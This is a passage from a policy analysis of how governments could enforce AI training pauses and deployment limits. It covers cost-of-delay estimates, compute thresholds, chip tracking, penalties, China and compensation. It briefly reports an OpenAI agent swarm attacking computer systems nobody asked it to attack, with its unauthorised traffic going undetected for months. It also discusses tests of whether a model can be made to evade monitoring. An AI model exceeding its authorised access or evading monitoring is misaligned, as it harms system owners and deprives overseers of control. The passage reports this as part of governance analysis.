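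Personal dislike probably affected how harshly officials acted, and the capability of the models affected whether they acted at all. A government that can stop models without published criteria can stop a dangerous one, but it can also spare a friend's. TikTok's investors got a year's delay from the one official who could enforce the law against them. AI investors who conclude that the president's favor can protect them will put more effort into staying on good terms with him than into fighting limits in Congress, and they may even profit when he stops a competitor.

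| Measure | Did it bind? | How long did it last? | What did it cost the owners? | What did the state give in return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Yes, within hours | 18 days | Well under $4 billion of sales | Nothing |
| Delay of GPT-5.6 | Yes, without an order | 13 days | No public figure | Nothing |
| Pentagon designation of Anthropic | Yes for defence contractors, but Anthropic kept its restrictions | Since February, in part | Up to hundreds of millions, by EFF's estimate | Nothing |
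| State laws | Mostly on paperwork | Since January in California | Probably little | Nothing |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | On documents and risk assessments so far | Enforceable since August | No public figure | Nothing |

The first two measures count as discipline because each made a company give up sales that its owners would have wanted. But both were brief, and neither affected the training of the next model.

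The June case also did not involve the stock market. Anthropic's owners were then a fairly small group who could not easily sell and had good reason to wait for the engineers to finish. Now that the shares trade daily, a second letter like Lutnick's would visibly lower their price within minutes, and the officials who sent it would have to explain the loss to voters.

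## What enforcing a pause or a deployment limit would take

The June order against Anthropic took two models off sale and left the company free to train their successor. No government has yet ordered a frontier AI firm to stop training. A training pause would be harder to enforce than a sales ban, though it would probably cost investors less in its first months.

A deployment limit cuts current revenue. At October's rate, Anthropic would lose about $40 billion in revenue if it sold nothing for six months. An official can easily check compliance by opening an account and typing a question. A pause lets the company keep selling its existing models, but cuts future revenue by delaying the better models its owners were counting on. Compliance is difficult to check, because a data centre training a new model looks from outside much like one answering customers' questions.

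Under a deployment limit, a developer can still use a model in-house to help build the next one. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated in the autumn of 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A pause does not address flaws in the models already on sale.

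### What people have proposed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI systems were speeding up the development of their successors, and a swarm of agents at OpenAI had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He wanted companies to take enough time over each model for outside evaluators to check it, but not to halt training. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He also warned that some kinds of cooperation between companies would be "legally challenging" without government support.

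Within a week, on 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A law that binds every developer avoids this problem, because companies that obey a statute have not made an agreement with each other.

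On 30 November Amodei outlined such a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Developers would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and evaluators would work inside the companies. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Officials could also use a process set out in the law to block any release, training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also wants companies to stay liable for harm and states to be free to go further in most areas, which the super PAC Leading the Future opposes.

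Anthropic has begun to apply milder versions of these limits to itself. It postponed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model from November to January, and it is trying a 14-day waiting period. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the company has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. Nobody can hold Anthropic to any of this, and in February it dropped an earlier promise about when it would train.

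Forecasters doubt that these steps would gain much time. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the six-week postponement delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low. Gould and Bostock used the same group's model of AI progress to estimate that a 60-day waiting period would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by only 126 days (2026, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*).

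| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (60 to 90 for Lifland) | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

The wait slows research only a little because researchers keep using the newest AI model that has finished its own wait, which is only slightly worse than the one still waiting. The two sets of estimates come from the same model of AI progress, so their agreement adds little confidence. But a 60-day wait would have to cause about three times the 126-day delay that Gould and Bostock estimate to gain even one of the extra years Amodei hoped for.

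Others want to stop altogether. Lifland thinks the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, has called for a pause until developers are much better at security and at making models behave as intended. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, objects that the listed traits describe existing products.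 Casar has since said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress.

### What a delay costs the owners

Suppose a limit makes every future dollar of profit arrive *d* years late and changes nothing else. Money that arrives later is worth less today, because an investor could have earned a return on it in the meantime. If investors require a return of *r* a year, the company loses this fraction of its value:

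**loss = 1 − 1 ÷ (1 + r)^d**

If investors require a 10% annual return, a six-month delay costs them about 4.7% of the company's value and a two-year delay about 17%. Anthropic's shares closed at $106.45 on 30 November, which made the company worth about $1.4 trillion, excluding options and convertible notes. At that value, a six-month delay costs $65 billion and a two-year delay $243 billion.

This formula is useful because it needs no forecast of profits. It overstates the loss in one way, because the company would keep earning revenue from today's models during a pause on training. It also leaves out bills the company would still have to pay. Anthropic has to pay $70.7 billion for compute and other commitments in the year after September 2026. If half of that were for training, and the chips stood idle for six months, the company would waste about $18 billion, or another 1.3% of its value.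 It could probably recover much of this by using the chips to serve customers or by renting them out.

A company that stopped alone would lose far more money than it would in a pause that applied to everyone. American frontier firms are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that stopped for six months could fall from first place to last, and Anthropic's customers can leave whenever they like. If stopping alone permanently cost Anthropic a tenth of its later profits, its loss would be three times as large as in a general pause.

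| Case | Loss in value | On $1.4 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause for every developer | 4.7% | $65 billion |
| Two-year pause for every developer | 17.4% | $243 billion |
| Pause announced as six months, with an even chance of lasting two years | 11.0% | $154 billion |
| Six-month pause for Anthropic alone, which loses a tenth of its later profits for good | 14.2% | $199 billion |

A 4.7% loss is about the size of the S&P 500's fall on 5 November, from which the market recovered quickly. Doubts about how long a pause would last, or whether rivals were obeying it, could easily cause larger losses than the pause itself.

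Some investors might even gain from a pause. Shareholders would break even if six months of extra safety work cut the chance of a company-destroying disaster by about five percentage points. Probably few of them believe that the risk is that large or that six months would reduce it that much. But *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. An investor who accepted his figure would consider the cost of a pause small.

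Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that investors will not let the companies slow down, because the capital committed to compute depends on moving fast. But Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its delay, although other news may explain the rise. The argument fits chipmakers better, because a pause would postpone a developer's profits but might cancel a chipmaker's orders.

### Describing what is forbidden

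A deployment limit can name a model, as the commerce secretary's June letter did, but a pause has to cover models that do not exist yet. Most proposals therefore describe such a model by the computing work needed to make it. The usual unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as a multiplication. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Compute Pause Button, a system that would stop any training run above a set amount of compute. A co-author founded the campaign group PauseAI.

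One argument for limiting compute, rather than relying on tests of dangerous abilities, is that tests can miss dangers nobody has thought of, while officials can measure compute before a model exists. Regulatory proposals commonly use two thresholds, 10²⁵ FLOP for a training run and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for a cluster of chips. A cluster of that size, roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, could do 10²⁵ operations in about 28 hours at full speed, so an inspector who came once a week could miss the whole run. Outside estimates put GPT-4, released in 2023, above 10²⁵ FLOP, so a pause that spared existing types of model would need a higher training threshold.

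Any fixed compute limit soon goes out of date, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that takes ten times the permitted compute today would fit under the limit in about two years at the slow rate, and in about seven months at the fast one. Al Ramiah and colleagues would let an expert panel revise the limit quickly, lowering it whenever a model reached a known level of performance with less compute than earlier models had needed.

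How much a limit slows AI development also depends on its wording. Anthropic has postponed pretraining but not research, so forecasters expect the delay to have little effect. Lifland would rather cap the total compute that companies may use for AI research and development. That would cover experiments as well as the final training run, but officials would have to decide which computing jobs count as research.

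A waiting period for new models needs a definition of "new", because developers save many slightly different versions, called checkpoints, during a single training run. In the LessWrong post *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests giving each checkpoint its own waiting period. The rule would cover a family of models once any of its checkpoints was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. A developer that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty, and an auditor could release a named checkpoint early to deal with an emergency.

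### Finding a hidden training run

Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run the finished model. Barnett therefore thinks governments should concentrate on training. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt. In the plan he describes, governments would require owners to move every large cluster of chips into monitored data centres, and would track new chips from the factory so that only those data centres received them.

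Enforcing a pause or a deployment limit is more feasible than it sounds, because a handful of factories make virtually all the most advanced AI chips and a fairly small number of large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power. Banking supervisors, by comparison, had to learn to follow money through thousands of institutions.

Engineers could also build limits into the chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues list caps on how much computing a chip may do, licences it needs to keep working, and designs that let it exchange data quickly only with a fixed set of other chips, which would make it hard to assemble a large cluster. Most of these mechanisms are not ready. Barnett says that ways of telling training apart from ordinary use exist only as prototypes and demonstrations, and that they would have to withstand attacks by hostile governments. Any pause in the next year or two would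 therefore depend mainly on people to enforce it.

Evaluators with the access of an ordinary employee could read a company's records of what its chips were doing, but they might overlook a lot. In the OpenAI incident, engineers noticed some unauthorised network traffic in May 2026 but did not understand it until an audit in July, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. A forbidden training run would be easier to spot than misbehaving agents, because it would occupy tens of thousands of chips for weeks and many employees would know about it. Some employees have already resigned over safety or argued with their executives, so legal protection and rewards for whistleblowers might be the cheapest form of monitoring.

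A waiting period is harder to police because an engineer could break it by opening a model too soon on a laptop. In annawang's scheme, the developer would give an auditor a hash of each checkpoint, a short code calculated from the model's exact contents that changes if anyone alters them. The auditor could later check that a model in use matched one filed long enough ago. The auditor could not detect an unfiled model this way, so they would also need to see what the staff were running.

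### Giving the order and punishing a breach

Someone has to decide that a model is too dangerous, and others can dispute that decision. Amodei wants a defined process that prevents arbitrary or secret judgements. Lifland supports the power to block models but thinks contested judgements are unavoidable because nobody can yet measure these risks well. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to stock exchanges, which stop trading when prices fall by an amount fixed in advance, so that nobody has to make the decision in a panic. A compute limit is also fixed in advance. It will sometimes stop a harmless model, but a company cannot easily dispute a number recorded by its own chips.

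The order also has to come early. A developer can copy a trained model in minutes, and the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. According to Barnett, proving that a company has deleted every copy is an unsolved problem. A government that waited until a dangerous model existed would have to watch its developer indefinitely. If the developer had already published the model, a deployment limit would be close to useless.

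Al Ramiah and colleagues compare their system to income tax, where the law sets the rate, employers withhold the tax from wages, and auditors look for cheating afterwards. A chip that will not run without a licence is the equivalent of withholding. Fines and chip seizures would follow an audit.

Fines alone would not deter the richest companies. A developer that secretly trained through a six-month pause would protect something like Anthropic's $65 billion of value and gain a lead over rivals that complied. If it had a 50% chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed $130 billion to deter it. The EU's maximum fine for a company with Anthropic's current sales is about $2.4 billion.

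A legislature could use stronger penalties, such as a ban on selling any model that a company had trained in breach of the pause. The ban would take away most of the gain from the breach, and the deployment limit would thereby help to enforce the pause. The company could still use the illegal model internally, so the law would have to let officials shut off its chips as well. The legislature could also make executives personally responsible. Since 2002, American chief executives who wilfully certify false company accounts have risked up to 20 years in prison, and a similar certificate could cover training runs.

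### Deciding when it ends

The proposals differ most in how they end. A waiting period ends automatically after a fixed number of days. Anthropic decides when its postponement ends, and says it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. Christiano's pause would last until safety research had improved greatly, and Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development.

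Investors and regulators both need a more definite end condition for a pause than "when it is safe". Rosenbacke and colleagues ask for a named person who takes each decision, a date, a number that an outsider can measure, and a power to stop that somebody has tested. An end condition could have the same parts. For example, a law might lift the pause when two licensed testers, working separately, had failed for 60 days to steal the model's weights or make it evade monitoring. It would also need a review date, in case no company could pass. There may be no known way to pass a test strict enough to be useful, and the pressure to weaken it would grow every month.

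### How governments could lose the power to stop

Barnett identifies developments that would prevent governments from restraining AI later, even if they all wanted to. Chips could spread to places where nobody tracks them. Developers could learn to train one model across many clusters, each too small for officials to notice. Better methods could make dangerous models possible on a modest computer. A company could also train a model that automates AI research, which would make controlling human researchers much less effective.

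He also rates how easily governments could reverse each of these. He thinks they could undo the political influence of AI companies, and that a country that refuses inspections might later accept them. It would be difficult to recover chips that had already spread, or to end a society's dependence on AI. Nobody could take back a more efficient training method or a published model.

Given these ratings, investors' resistance matters more than it seems to. If Barnett is right, a successful campaign against regulation could do permanent harm even if voters turned against the industry a few years later, because the methods and chips would have spread by then. He adds that nobody can tell in advance where the point of no return is, and concludes that governments should act early.

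Some of this is speculative, and *The Closing Window* gives no probabilities. Monitoring may also improve faster than evasion. But the first measures Barnett recommends would cost little compared with a pause. He wants governments to locate existing chips, require new ones to report their location, fund research on monitoring, and make developers report dangerous capabilities. None of these would lower a developer's profits much, but investors may still oppose them because they would make a later pause possible.

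### China

The most common objection to a pause is that China would overtake the United States. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese developers kept their current pace, a six-month American pause would use up at least half of that lead.

According to Mowshowitz's account of the November essay, Amodei replies that the United States has other ways to slow China down, chiefly tighter chip controls, and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. This reply works for a waiting period but not for a long pause, which Amodei opposes partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland accepts that the lead limits how long the United States could pause alone, but concludes that it needs an agreement with China if safety takes many years and the lead is less than one.

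The Chinese companies might also slow down somewhat if the Americans did. Some of them train on American models' answers, so an American pause would leave them with less to learn from. They are also short of chips, partly because Beijing has restricted purchases from Nvidia. Neither constraint would reassure a defence minister for long, and a Chinese company that had caught up could keep developing its models without the Americans.

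An agreement would depend on inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union let inspectors onto each other's missile sites from the late 1980s, while they were still rivals. Barnett suggests that satellite pictures, electricity use and records of chip sales could provide some of the same information without visits to military sites. He doubts that leaders would accept intrusive inspections today, though he thinks fear of a disaster could change that. The two governments have taken one small step by planning a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

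If Beijing did sign an agreement, it could probably make its companies comply faster than Washington could. It had Didi's app removed from app stores within days. But American investors would have little reason to trust Beijing, because China has no independent courts or newspapers that could expose secret cheating by the state. Inspectors would have to make up for that lack.

The physicist Steven Koonin, a former under secretary in the US Energy Department, has raised the broader objection that no single country can restrain the development of AI. He is probably right about the long run. In the short run, the United States could slow the most expensive training runs without anyone else's consent, because most of the world's AI chips are in American data centres, and the country and its allies make nearly all the equipment that chip factories need. The number of chips elsewhere is growing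 rapidly, so his objection gets stronger each year.

### Would a pause protect the leaders, and could officials run it?

Some critics suspect that the leading companies want a pause because it would preserve their lead. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race when its chief executive proposed to slow it. He agreed that commercial competition was dangerous but did not think the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

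Different kinds of limit favour different companies. A ceiling on compute stops only the companies that have reached it, so the others can catch up. A licence that costs millions of dollars increases the leaders' advantage. A waiting period most slows the company with the best model, provided that the law compares each model with the best available anywhere. If the law compared each model with the same company's previous one, as annawang's scheme seems to, it would slow the followers just as much. Anthropic's shareholders should therefore prefer licences to ceilings, and legislators can use that preference as a rough check on whom a bill would help.

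The objection that governments lack the expertise is stronger. Federal testers showed some competence when they judged Anthropic's repairs in June, but officials and the company never agreed on whether the original flaw was serious. Governments also struggle to match AI companies' salaries. Amodei's plan would let agencies license private testers, as stock-market regulators rely on private auditors. Those testers would need income from somewhere other than the companies they examine, or they would have the same reason to be lenient as a developer grading itself.

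Counting chips takes much less expertise than judging whether a model is safe, which is a strong argument for starting with limits on compute even though they are crude. A second count can correct most counting mistakes, but officials who misjudge a model's behaviour may allow a disaster or block a harmless product.

### Lowering investors' resistance

Treating developers equally would help shareholders in most of them, who would lose much more if their company stopped alone than if its rivals stopped too. This works only if shareholders believe that rivals are obeying, so monitoring protects them as well as the public. Shareholders in a company that intended to comply should welcome inspectors at its competitors. Chip companies would gain nothing from equal treatment. Some own shares in developers, but that would reduce their losses only slightly.

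A fixed end date matters almost as much. In the table above, adding an even chance that a six-month pause would last two years more than doubled the cost, from $65 billion to $154 billion. Similar uncertainty raised the cost of China's 2021 regulatory campaign, when investors could not tell how far it would go. But a government that promises an end date gives up some safety, since the danger may not have passed by then. It could reduce this conflict by requiring the legislature to vote on each extension. Investors could then roughly estimate the odds of an extension, and the pause could not continue by default.

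The simplest form of compensation would cover the bills that fall due during a pause. The US Constitution probably would not require compensation for a temporary halt, but Germany's payments to its nuclear companies ended their lawsuits. In the example above, the government would have to pay Anthropic about $18 billion for six months of idle chips, and the whole industry several times as much. Voters who have just rejected data centres would be unlikely to welcome that. The government could get something for its money by renting the idle chips for safety research or public science, but a promise to pay for unused capacity would still encourage companies to order too much. It would cost the government less to pass a law extending compute contracts by the length of the pause, so that developers pay later for the capacity they did not use. The cost would fall instead on the cloud companies and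 their lenders, who would also object.

The timing of the law may matter more than any of these. Legislators find it easiest to act after a disaster, but they then write rules in a hurry, and investors take the whole loss at once. If Congress granted the power to order a pause in a quiet year, companies could put a clause about it into their next compute contracts, and anyone who bought shares afterwards would know the risk. The immediate cost would also be small. If investors saw a one-in-ten chance that the government would ever order a six-month pause, Anthropic would lose about 0.5% of its value, or $6.5 billion. Its shares often move by more than that in a day.

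A quiet year is also risky, because the companies have the most influence when few voters are watching. New York's legislators found this when their safety law lost its ban on dangerous releases. Congress would have to write the compute limit, the inspectors' access and the penalties into the statute. If it left them to an agency, the industry's lawyers would have years to try to weaken them.
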